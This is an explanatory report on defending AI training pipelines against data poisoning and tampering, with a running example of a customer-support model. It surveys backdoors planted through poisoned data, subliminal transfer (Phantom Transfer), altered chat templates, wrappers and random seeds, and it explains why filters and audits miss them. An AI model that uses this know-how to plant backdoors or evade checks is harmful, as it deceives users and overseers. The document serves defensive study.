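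If the developer deletes every flagged document, it loses only a thousandth of the data, but it could remove the poison without learning that it was there. Finding out whether anyone attacked is much harder, because only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned, and a person who spent one minute on each flagged document would need more than eight years of full-time work to read them all.

The same filter is far more useful to the support company. Of the company's 200,000 records, 50 are poisoned, and the filter would flag 49 or 50 of those along with about 200 clean ones. Staff could read all 250 in a day, and since one in five would be poisoned, they would discover the attack and probably identify the contractor behind it.

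An attacker who expects a filter can plant more. If only one poisoned document in a hundred gets through, the attacker needs 25,000 so that 250 survive. This calculation assumes that:

- 250 surviving documents are enough to poison the model, as in the experiment;
- the survivors work as well as the ones the filter caught;
- all 25,000 reach the filter in the first place;
- each document has the same 1 per cent chance of getting through, regardless of the others.

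At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker using comments would have to try nearly 19 million pages, about 630,000 of them with comment sections, to get 25,000 documents as far as the filter.

The hardest assumption to defend is that every poisoned document has an equal chance of getting through the filter. A filter tends to miss particular kinds of text, so an attacker who finds a kind that it always misses needs only 250 documents again. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects it, but this holds only if the attacker has no copy of the filter to test against.

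Banerjee and Aarne make the same calculation in tokens. They start with 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99 per cent, the attacker would need 29 million tokens, which is equivalent to 25,000 documents. If it catches 99.9 per cent, the attacker would need 287 million, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of the 100 trillion tokens they assume for a very large model. Their document length looks too low, since Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which would raise the totals to 42 million and 420 million.

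Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extremely accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model. Greater accuracy still helps, because raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent forces the attacker to plant 250,000 documents instead of 25,000, and a campaign of that size is harder to hide. More persuasively, they expect real filters to discard enough clean data to make the model worse, although their calculation assumes no false positives. A filter that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of a billion documents would throw away 50 million.

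### Testing the filter with planted samples

These calculations all depend on the filter's catch rate, which somebody has to measure. Banerjee and Aarne recommend "canary testing", in which staff plant known bad samples and check that the filter catches them. If the filter misses them, someone may have tampered with it.

Planting more samples gives a more reliable measure of the filter's catch rate. If the support company plants 300 and the filter catches them all, the company can be fairly confident that the catch rate for that kind of sample is at least 99 per cent, because a filter that catches exactly 99 per cent would catch all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. Catching ten out of ten is weak evidence, because a filter that catches only 80 per cent would do that about one time in ten. Staff must keep the list of planted samples secret from anyone who can edit the filter, and must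 delete any samples the filter misses before training begins.

This test would not reveal that an attacker had added the fraudster's phone number to the filter's approved list, because the filter would still flag planted records with other false numbers. Planted samples show whether a filter has become worse in general, but staff can find a narrow gap only by comparing the filter and its lists with an approved copy.

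They also reveal nothing about kinds of poison that nobody thought to plant. An attacker who knows the usual tests will choose something else.

### Synthetic examples and subliminal learning

Synthetic examples are training examples written by another model. The support company might use this month's model to write 20,000 conversations for training next month's model. If this month's model later turns out to have a backdoor, staff will need to know which conversations it wrote.

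The last screening step is to record which model generated each synthetic example. Banerjee and Aarne consider this critical because of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait of a "teacher" model by training on data the teacher wrote, even though the data has nothing to do with the trait. In one experiment that Draganov and colleagues describe, the student came to like owls after training on random numbers. A filter that looks for suspicious content would not flag such data.

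In those experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. It almost vanished when researchers trained Qwen, a model from Alibaba, on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer who records the source of all training data could therefore be especially suspicious of data from models built on the same base as the one being trained, and worry less about the rest.

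### Phantom Transfer

Phantom Transfer, an attack by Draganov and colleagues first released in February 2026 and since revised, undermines that reassurance. It adapts subliminal learning to work between unrelated models and on ordinary questions and answers.

Researchers told a teacher model to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer briefly. The teacher then answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. The researchers deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament" for the United Kingdom. An AI judge rated each remaining answer three times, and they discarded any it rated as even slightly favourable to the target. A typical remaining answer was "59°", in response to a question about converting 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

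Finally, they fine-tuned student models on these answers and asked each one 50 versions of "Name your favourite...". Students trained on clean answers almost never named the target, while those trained on poisoned answers often did, including when the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 and the student was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The main experiments compare six treatments of the data before training. One removes a random tenth of the examples as a baseline. Two filters, one that counts words and one that uses an AI judge, each have two versions. In the "basic" version, the defender is looking for poison without knowing the method or the target, while in the "oracle" version the defender knows both. The sixth treatment has another model paraphrase every answer. The table gives the share of questions that GPT-4.1 answered by naming the target after training on data from Gemma 3.

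| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Word counts, basic | 74% | 86% | 10% | 54% |
| Word counts, oracle | 80% | 88% | 20% | 52% |
| AI judge, basic | 74% | 74% | 31% | 58% |
| AI judge, oracle | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

No filter flagged more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples. On clean data, the basic word counter flagged 3.6 per cent and the basic judge 7.8 per cent, so a flag was almost no evidence that an example was poisoned.

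Paraphrasing sometimes made a large difference, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from both it and the oracle judge marginal. It cut the Stalin result from 33 to 8 per cent and, in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, the Reagan result from 78 to 24 per cent. But the effect is erratic, and the United Kingdom result in the same small model rose from 36 to 52 per cent.

Paraphrasing works more reliably against cruder poison. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned web pages, gibberish survived in 1.2 per cent of them and a jailbreak's trigger in 6.7 per cent. However, claims that one brand was better survived in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting would probably have made most of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment ineffective.

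Draganov and colleagues tried five more defences on some of the attacks. One of these, a classifier, gave the defender the greatest advantage because it was trained on real poisoned examples from all four targets. It eliminated the Stalin preference in GPT-4.1 Mini but left the other three at 34 to 56 per cent.

The attack's one large limitation is that its success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and most of the experiments used data that was entirely poisoned. A plausible reason is that clean text never contains a rare trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor, whereas clean answers can outweigh a faint slant. The contractor could not carry out this attack with fifty poisoned records among 200,000.

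A supplier who sold the company a whole set of synthetic conversations could slant them through the instructions given to the model that wrote them. The model's name would not reveal the slant. The company should also ask for the instructions, although a dishonest supplier can lie about them.

Phantom Transfer can also plant a backdoor. In one version, half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned, and the students favoured Catholicism more strongly when the question mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing.

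Draganov and colleagues then audited the trained models. Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model interrogates another, gave poisoned models nearly the same scores as a clean one. Direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better on models with a constant bias towards Reagan. An AI judge reported that something was off in every evaluation of these models, but also in 30 per cent of evaluations of the clean model. Giving the model an opening such as "My loyalty is to" and letting it continue produced mixed results. Direct questions and supplied openings both worked much less well on the backdoored models, as one would expect when the auditor doesn't know to mention Reagan.

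These results all concern preferences, and nobody has shown that the same method could teach a model to approve fraudulent refunds. Draganov and colleagues also did not formally test whether people reading the data could spot a pattern that the software missed. The answers looked harmless to the researchers, even though they knew what they were looking for.

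## Sealing data, code and weights so that changes show

After the support company screens and approves a set of records, anyone with write access can still change them before training, or change the weights afterwards. Sealing means hashing the approved files and signing the hashes, so that later changes show.

A single hash of all 200,000 records would show that something had changed, but not which record. An auditor checking one record would also need all the others. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value commits to every item in a collection, solves both problems.

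### A Merkle tree by hand

This example builds a hash tree from four refund records, each with a ticket number and a label that teaches the model to approve the refund (1) or refuse it (2). Real trees use a hash such as SHA-256, but this one uses a simpler fingerprint that is easier to follow on paper. The fingerprint is the last two digits of 3 times the first number plus 7 times the second. Ticket 42 with the label "approve" gives 3 × 42 + 7 × 1 = 133, so its fingerprint is 33. The same rule then combines fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

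| Item | Original fingerprint | After someone changes ticket 69 to "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 42, approve | 33 | 33 |
| Ticket 55, refuse | 79 | 79 |
| Ticket 69, refuse | 21 | **14** |
| Ticket 93, approve | 86 | 86 |
| Tickets 42 and 55 combined | 52 | 52 |
| Tickets 69 and 93 combined | 65 | **44** |
| Root | 11 | **64** |

The new label changes the record's fingerprint, then the fingerprint of its pair, then the root. If the data manager signed a root of 11, the training program will compute 64 instead and stop. Unlike SHA-256, the toy rule has only 100 possible results, so a forger could easily find other records that lead to 11.

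To prove that ticket 69 belongs to the original set, the company shows an auditor that record and two fingerprints, 86 and 52. The auditor computes 21 from the record, combines it with 86 to get 65, and combines 52 with 65 to get 11. The other three records stay private.

Each further level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Seventeen levels hold 131,072 records and eighteen hold 262,144, so the support company needs eighteen for its 200,000 records. Proving that one of those records is in the tree takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes at 32 bytes each. The company should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who sees the hash of a short record could guess the contents and check each guess against the hash.

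Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, built such a tree for about 9,600 traffic recordings, with each label included in the hash. The experiment also showed why test scores are a poor substitute for hashing. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, the trained model classified 95.7 per cent of trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Trucks made up only 2.7 per cent of the recordings, so misclassifying every truck would lower accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

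This is a single-author preprint on one small model, and the 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. The arithmetic about rare classes still holds, so the support company's model could mishandle one rare kind of refund and still score well overall.

### Web pages that change after listing

Hashes also help with datasets that consist of web addresses. An attacker can buy a domain after the publisher has listed it and replace its pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different content at the same address.

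Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets that list the addresses of images, most of them with captions. In 2022 they looked for expired domains in those addresses that a registrar was offering for sale. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, the attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. The buyer of a domain could replace the pictures but not the captions. The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

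As a defence, the publisher hashes each picture when listing it and stores the hash beside the picture's address. A developer who later downloads the picture hashes it again and discards it if the two hashes differ. This check catches pictures replaced by the new owner of an expired domain. It also rejects harmless pictures that the website has merely resized or recompressed, because those changes alter the hash too.

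Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the checks. The researchers also supplied the code for checking hashes to the most popular download tool. There seems to be no later count of how many publishers use these checks. Current advice is similar. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from an industry coalition that began with signed records for photographs and video, describes a signed list of addresses with a hash for each file. One of its examples uses SHA-1, a poor choice because researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

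### Signing and checking a model

A language model usually comes as a folder of files. The signing tool hashes each file, lists the names and hashes, and signs the list. In Sigstore, an open-source signing system, the resulting package contains the list, the signature, and the certificate or public key needed to verify the signature (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025, *Sentry*).

The publisher has to decide where to keep the secret key. *model-signing 1.1.1*, a tool from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), can use either an ordinary key file or a key held in a hardware device. A thief can copy a key file and use it anywhere. A device can keep its key from being copied, although an intruder who controls the connected computer may still be able to request signatures.

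Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as the one behind a work account, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity. When Google proposed this for AI models in October 2023, it argued that publishers find keys hard to manage and often leak them. An attacker would target the login account instead.

The person checking the model must specify whose signature they expect. Otherwise an attacker could replace the model, sign the replacement under another name and pass the check. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes a claimed identity and an identity provider along with the model and its signature.

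OpenSSF advises developers to sign a model when they train it and to check it every time they use it. The support company would check the base model on download and again before fine-tuning, then check the fine-tuned model whenever a serving machine loads it.

If a check fails, the machine should refuse the files, alert staff and keep running the last version that passed. The list of hashes shows which file differs. Staff should keep the rejected copy as evidence. Many failures will have harmless causes, such as an interrupted download. Staff who see many of these may start ignoring the check, so no one person should be able to override it.

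### Who signs models today

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 1.0 of the OpenSSF tool came out in April 2025 and handles models of any size or format. A shared specification followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to verify that models are authentic and untampered.

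NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue as part of publishing them. OpenSSF says that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the standard, but the integration it describes is a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. This would also sign a model that someone had altered between training and upload.

These accounts come from organisations that promote the standard, and they don't include the share of all models that are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, but before the standard existed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) sets out maturity levels for organisations adopting signing and again uses NVIDIA as its example.

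The support company may well find that its base model has no signature. It can then hash the files when it first downloads them and sign the list of hashes with its own key. This will catch later changes to the files on the company's machines, but it can't show that the download was genuine.

### What a signature over the weights misses

A signature protects only the files on its list, and a model's behaviour depends on its chat template as well as its weights. The template is a small program that runs every time the model answers, arranging the system prompt and the user's messages into the format the model learned in training.

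Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, left the weights alone and altered the chat template so that it added a hidden instruction whenever a chosen phrase appeared. Across the eighteen models they tested, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent on average when the phrase was present, and did not measurably fall otherwise. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. *BadTemplate* (2026) also shows that an attacker can alter a template without the user noticing.

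Many people download models in GGUF, a format that packs compressed weights and the chat template into one file. A signature on that file would cover both, but the developer often releases only the uncompressed weights, and volunteers make the GGUF version. The developer's signature doesn't match the new file, and the volunteer may not have signed it.

Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. That is few enough for people to review, so a hosting site could plausibly keep a list of approved template hashes and flag any template not on it.

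In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the wrapper, which is the code that prepares a model's input and processes its answer, and the separate file that holds the wrapper's settings. The changes made the wrapper add harmless text to answers. On five recent models, this text appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of cases with no defence, and in 75 to 82 per cent when a signature covered the weights or software packages but not the wrapper and its settings.

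The signature probably didn't cause the drop, because it didn't cover the altered files. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100 per cent to how the software displayed, interpreted or filtered the answers. They also say that signing the whole bundle blocks the attack. This follows from how signatures work, provided the checker requires the original publisher's signature, because an attacker can also sign an altered bundle.

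The support company should therefore sign everything that shapes an answer:

- the weights, including any small add-on produced by fine-tuning;
- the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens;
- the chat template and the system prompt;
- the wrapper code, its settings and the definitions of tools such as the one that issues refunds.

### Files that run code when opened

Opening some model files can run an attacker's program. Pickle, a format that the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch has long used to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. An attacker can add an instruction to run other code, which may run when the file is loaded. Staff must therefore check a file's signature before opening it, even if they only want to inspect it.

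Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores a model's weights and a description of how to arrange them, but no code to run. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation. Safetensors is the better choice for weights, but the file can still hold a backdoored model, and the same folder can still contain scripts. If the support company can get a model only as a pickle file, it should convert the file on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, then sign the converted copy.

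Chat templates are programs too. Fogel and colleagues describe an earlier flaw in one popular tool that let a malicious template run any code on the computer. Running templates in a restricted environment fixes that flaw but doesn't stop them from giving the model hidden instructions.

### Recording how the model was made

A signature on the weights shows who released them, but not what went into them. To show that, the company needs a provenance record, which is a signed statement of what an artefact was made from, how, and by whom. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for such records in ordinary software. Google proposed applying it to AI by treating training data as an input and training as the "build", the step that turns source code into a finished program in ordinary software.

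The record for the support company's fine-tuning run would list:

- the hash of the base model;
- the Merkle root of the 200,000 records;
- the hashes of the training script and its settings;
- the system that ran the training, and when;
- the hash of the new weights.

The training system should write and sign this record automatically, so that an engineer can't produce a more favorable version afterwards. If someone swapped the dataset, its root would differ from the one the data manager approved. C2PA's guidance similarly lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as "ingredients" of the new model. It also suggests making a record for each copy saved partway through training that refers to the previous copy.

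Google said in 2023 that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pre-trained models. Fogel and colleagues found in 2026 that open models still lacked comparable guarantees for their templates. A compromised training system could also write a false record, so the company needs separate ways to check that the record matches the actual training.

### Logs, approvals and storage

Someone who steals the signing key can sign both a poisoned model and a false provenance record for it. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public or shared append-only list whose past entries cannot be changed without detection. Such logs commonly use a Merkle tree, so anyone who saved yesterday's root hash can check that today's log still contains yesterday's entries.

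If the company's serving machines accept only models that appear in the log, the thief has to add the poisoned model to the log. Staff who monitor the log can then spot a release the company didn't make. The same structure can protect activity logs.

The company can also require two people to sign each release, so that one stolen key or one dishonest employee isn't enough to release a tampered version. To show the second signer what changed, software can compare the old and new Merkle trees from the root down, following only the branches that differ. If someone has edited fifty of the 200,000 records, it finds all fifty in fewer than 2,000 comparisons. The signer can then read those fifty records rather than the whole dataset, which is too large to inspect.

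Hashes can reveal a change but can't undo it. To restore the original, the company needs a good copy in write-once storage, where files can't be altered or deleted before a set date. This suits the weights, but it conflicts with privacy if a customer asks the company to delete a conversation stored this way.

The company can resolve this by putting only the hashes in write-once storage and keeping the conversations elsewhere. It can then delete a conversation and its random number while leaving the old hash in the tree, so the root stays the same and the proofs for other records still work. The trained model may still have learned something from the deleted conversation.

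### How Atlas joins the parts

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, combined these tools in a prototype at Intel Labs. It is meant for cases in which several companies contribute to one model and don't fully trust each other. A fine-tuning run would go through these steps:

1. Software on the training machine hashes the base model, the data and the other inputs, and checks them against approved values.
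2. The training runs inside a trusted execution environment, which shields it from the machine's operator.
3. At the end, the software lists the inputs, the outputs and what happened, and signs this record with a key generated in the protected area.
4. The record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, which link it to earlier steps.
5. A transparency log stores the record in an append-only Merkle tree.
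6. A later user checks the signatures and hashes, then follows the links back as far as their own rules require.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time. The tests covered BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, and versions of a search-ranking model built on models with about 2 billion. The support company's base model is about 35 times larger than those 2-billion-parameter models. Spoczynski and colleagues also acknowledge that hardware support for attesting what graphics processors (GPUs) are running is still a difficulty. Atlas depends on the log's operator being honest and the protective hardware having no known flaws.

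### How long checking takes

Operators may skip a check that delays every restart. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an older 1.6-billion-parameter model that took up 8.6 gigabytes in their tests. At that rate, hashing the support company's 140 gigabytes would take about seven minutes.

Sentry hashes the model on the GPU, where it will run. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Its fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The highest figure is for SHA-3, which is newer than SHA-256. The advantage for SHA-256 was at most about 52 times on the GPUs tested, because CPUs have special instructions for that hash.

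Gan and Ghodsi also report speeding up dataset authentication by up to 180 times. Loading, checking and preparing the data together sped up by less, up to 27 times for images and 10 times for text, because reading files from storage takes so long. Sentry checks data as it loads, using a hash that gives the same total in any order, so the examples can be shuffled. But the total is ready only after the last batch, when the model has already trained on the data, so a mismatch means discarding that run.

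Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, claim that GPUs can cut the time needed to check a 100-gigabyte model's integrity from minutes to seconds, but they give no measured timings. Their estimates for ordinary processors are also inconsistent. They estimate several minutes for one 100-gigabyte model, but their estimate for 10,000 smaller models works out at roughly 35 to 70 seconds per 100 gigabytes.

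Even a seven-minute check is fast enough for the support company, which loads a new model about once a month and can check it before switching over. GPU hashing matters more to an operator that has thousands of models or starts new machines whenever demand rises. It also shortens the time between checking a file and using it, when an attacker could alter the copy in memory.

### Poison that comes before the seal

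A valid seal shows only that a file has not changed since someone signed it, so the contractor's fifty records pass all these checks if they were already in the dataset when it was signed. A publisher can also unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

Carlini and colleagues describe an attack that alters data just before it is sealed. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before the program copies it. The editors soon correct the live page, but the snapshot keeps the false text. The snapshot's hash is still valid because it was computed after the edit.

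Carlini and colleagues suggest snapshotting articles in random order, or holding edits back long enough for trusted editors' corrections to reach the snapshot. The support company could similarly wait a few weeks before signing new records, so that staff can remove a suspicious one if a customer complains or a refund looks wrong.

The seals make poisoned data easier to clean up once someone discovers it. Suppose staff trace fifty false records to the contractor in March. They can use the Merkle trees to find which monthly datasets included those records, and the provenance records to find which models were trained on those datasets. The company can then withdraw those models and restore an earlier one from write-once storage. Without the provenance records, it would have to suspect every model it had trained since the contractor arrived.

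## Checking that training and serving followed the record

The obvious way to check whether the support company's provenance record is true is to repeat the training from the listed inputs and see whether it produces the same weights.

### Why nobody knows the right hash in advance

A publisher can list the hash of a finished file. But training changes the weights at every step, and nobody can tell what they should be after step 5,000 without running all 5,000 steps. An auditor can therefore only check training by comparing one run with another.

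Two runs of the same training job can produce different weights even if nobody tampered with either. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. If the machine adds −65,504 and 1 first, the exact answer of −65,503 doesn't fit the format and rounds to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0 instead of 1.

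GPUs split large sums into parts, and different types split them differently. Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Ampere chips add sixteen products in two groups of eight, while the newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once. The tiny rounding differences build up over a long training run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that results diverged across three types of GPU even with the same software, data order and random seed. If even one weight differs in its last digit, the hashes won't match.

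An auditor could compare the weights themselves and allow for small differences, but this takes a lot of storage. Saving 10,000 snapshots of the company's 140-gigabyte model would take 1.4 petabytes, while their SHA-256 hashes would take 320 kilobytes. The hashes are useful only if a rerun matches exactly. An auditor who repeats the whole run needs only the hashes, but one who repeats a stretch from the middle also needs the snapshot at its start, because training can't be restarted from a hash.

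### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer regularly saves snapshots of the model's weights and records the data used between them. An auditor reruns the training between some of the snapshots and accepts the proof if each result is close enough to the next saved snapshot.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how to forge such a proof with much less work than an honest one takes. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the forger, who already has a copy of the final weights, carries out a few genuine training steps, then invents data that makes one more step jump from those early weights to the final ones. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the weakness of such schemes to hardware differences, which force the auditor to accept approximate matches.

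The support company could make this forgery harder by accepting only training examples from its signed Merkle tree, which would exclude invented data. But *Proof-of-Learning* counts a proof as forged only if it took less computation than honest training. That definition suits disputes over who trained a model. Someone planting a backdoor may be willing to use more computation than an honest trainer, so a scheme that only increases the computation needed to cheat offers weak protection.

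Another approach tests whether the model learned from the stated data. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Choi and colleagues that resists several of the known forgeries. It assumes that a model temporarily overfits the examples it has just seen, so a snapshot should do unusually well on the data the trainer claims to have used just before saving it. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this overfitting may not always happen. The method also seems better at confirming that the 200,000 listed records were used than at revealing fifty unlisted ones.

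### Repeating a run exactly

Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the hardware differences so that an auditor could compare hashes. Their trainer computes in a 64-bit format and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. The differences between GPUs start in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if both round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 while the auditor's computes 2.5001, the trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. The trainer logs a choice only when its result is near a boundary, because copying every choice would cause a different error. If the trainer's GPU computed 2.9999 and rounded up to 3, an auditor whose GPU computed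 3.0001 would round up to 4.

If repeating the training gives identical weights, both sides can build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their snapshots and compare the roots. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to find the first snapshot that doesn't match, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 snapshots. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between that snapshot and the one before it.

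The method reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The largest model tested was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, about one six-hundredth the size of the support company's model. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that proof-of-learning would need over 140 times as much storage if it compared weights at every step. But the auditor still has to repeat the entire run, and *Hawkeye*, which Srivastava and Boneh also worked on, describes the storage overhead of the rounding choices as high.

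*Hawkeye* avoids the need for the log by simulating the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers to three generations of NVIDIA chips to work out how each one adds and rounds, then wrote software that does the same. The software matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices (grids of numbers). The operator only has to tell the auditor which GPU it used. But Badash and colleagues have not yet built the simulator into a whole model, and operations such as attention, which lets a language model relate one word to others, need further work.

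The support company has the simpler option of rerunning its fine-tuning on identical hardware, because software settings can make a run repeatable on a single type of GPU. These settings often slow training considerably, but fine-tuning on 200,000 records is a small job compared with pre-training.

### Proofs that keep the data private

An auditor who repeats the training must see the data, which for the support company means customers' conversations. A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private numbers. The trainer first publishes commitments, which bind it to specific weights and data without disclosing them. Software then turns the training arithmetic into equations and checks them at random points. A false calculation has a negligible chance of passing these checks.

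The difficulty is how long the proof takes to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Srivastava and colleagues give a higher figure of 22 minutes.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) handles much larger models by proving LoRA training, which takes less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on. For one step on one example with a 13-billion-parameter model, the system took 554 seconds to make the commitments, 249 seconds to produce the proof and 3.7 seconds to check it. At that rate, one pass through the support company's 200,000 records would take a single GPU about five years. A hundred GPUs might finish in 19 days if they could divide the steps between them, but the company's model is more than five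 times as large as the one tested.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much faster 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, with the proof tied to a committed dataset. The preprint contains long passages on unrelated subjects, such as recognising gestures from Wi-Fi signals, so the figures need independent confirmation.

Liang and colleagues' own system proves less than the phrase "proof of training" in its full title suggests. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves the model's score on it. This stops the trainer from tuning the model to a known test or swapping in another model, but it doesn't show how the trainer produced the weights. A model with the refund backdoor could get an excellent score without cheating on the test, because the auditor's text wouldn't contain the secret code.

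Liang and colleagues estimated the proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model by adding up separate measurements of individual operations on synthetic numbers, rather than by timing one complete proof. The initial commitment would take roughly another half-hour, though the trainer can reuse it.

| Method | Largest model or test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled rounding | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | A second full training run, plus a log of rounding choices |
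| *Hawkeye* | Single matrix multiplications, up to 4,096 by 4,096 | No extra work for the operator, but a slow check on an ordinary processor |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds to prove one step |
| *VeriLoRA* | OPT, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds to commit to and prove one step on one example |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds to prove a finished model's score, plus the commitment |

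So far, proofs of the training itself have covered models with 13 billion parameters only for single steps of a light form of fine-tuning. None of these methods has verified the complete training of a model the size of the support company's. Like signatures, they can't detect bad data.

### Tampering with random numbers

Training depends on random numbers, which set the order of the examples and often the starting values of new weights. Software generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the method can compute the whole sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes how an attacker could manipulate the seed, a software library that supplies the numbers, or the machine-learning framework itself. Earlier researchers showed that changing only the order of training examples can plant a backdoor. A hash of the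 dataset would not reveal this, because the dataset still contains the same examples.

Prabhu and colleagues found a wide range of default settings:

- PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's source of randomness, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the clock.
- Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed".
- JAX requires the user to supply a seed.
- TensorFlow Federated, which trains one model across many participants, uses the clock when it adds noise to hide each participant's data.

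That noise is meant to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is published. A participant who knows the server's start time to within ten seconds has only about 10 million possible seeds to try. With the right seed, the participant can subtract the noise and perhaps reconstruct other people's data.

Prabhu and colleagues built a defence, RNGGuard, with two modes. The static mode makes the program use approved generators and seeds. The dynamic mode runs statistical tests on the numbers during training. In an experiment with a small image classifier, one pass through the data took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. With differential privacy, which already slows training, the static mode added only 16.5 per cent to the time.

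RNGGuard detected a tampered function that gave the weights the wrong spread of starting values. Statistical tests are less useful against a predictable seed, because the numbers can look random to anyone who doesn't know the seed.

Rerunning the training won't expose a maliciously chosen seed either, because the auditor uses the same seed and gets the same result. An engineer could in principle try thousands of seeds and keep the one whose data order did the most harm. The support company can prevent this by signing the dataset first, then having a second person pick the seed at random. It should record that seed for the auditor but keep any seed used for privacy noise secret.

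### How many stretches to rerun

Repeating the whole training run doubles the cost of training, so an auditor may prefer a spot check. Suppose the company divides its run into 1,000 segments and someone has altered 10 of them. The auditor reruns 50 segments chosen at random.

Each altered segment has about a 95 per cent chance of escaping selection. The chance that all ten escape is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, so the auditor finds at least one about 40 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure of finding one, the auditor must rerun about 260 segments, more than a quarter of the training.

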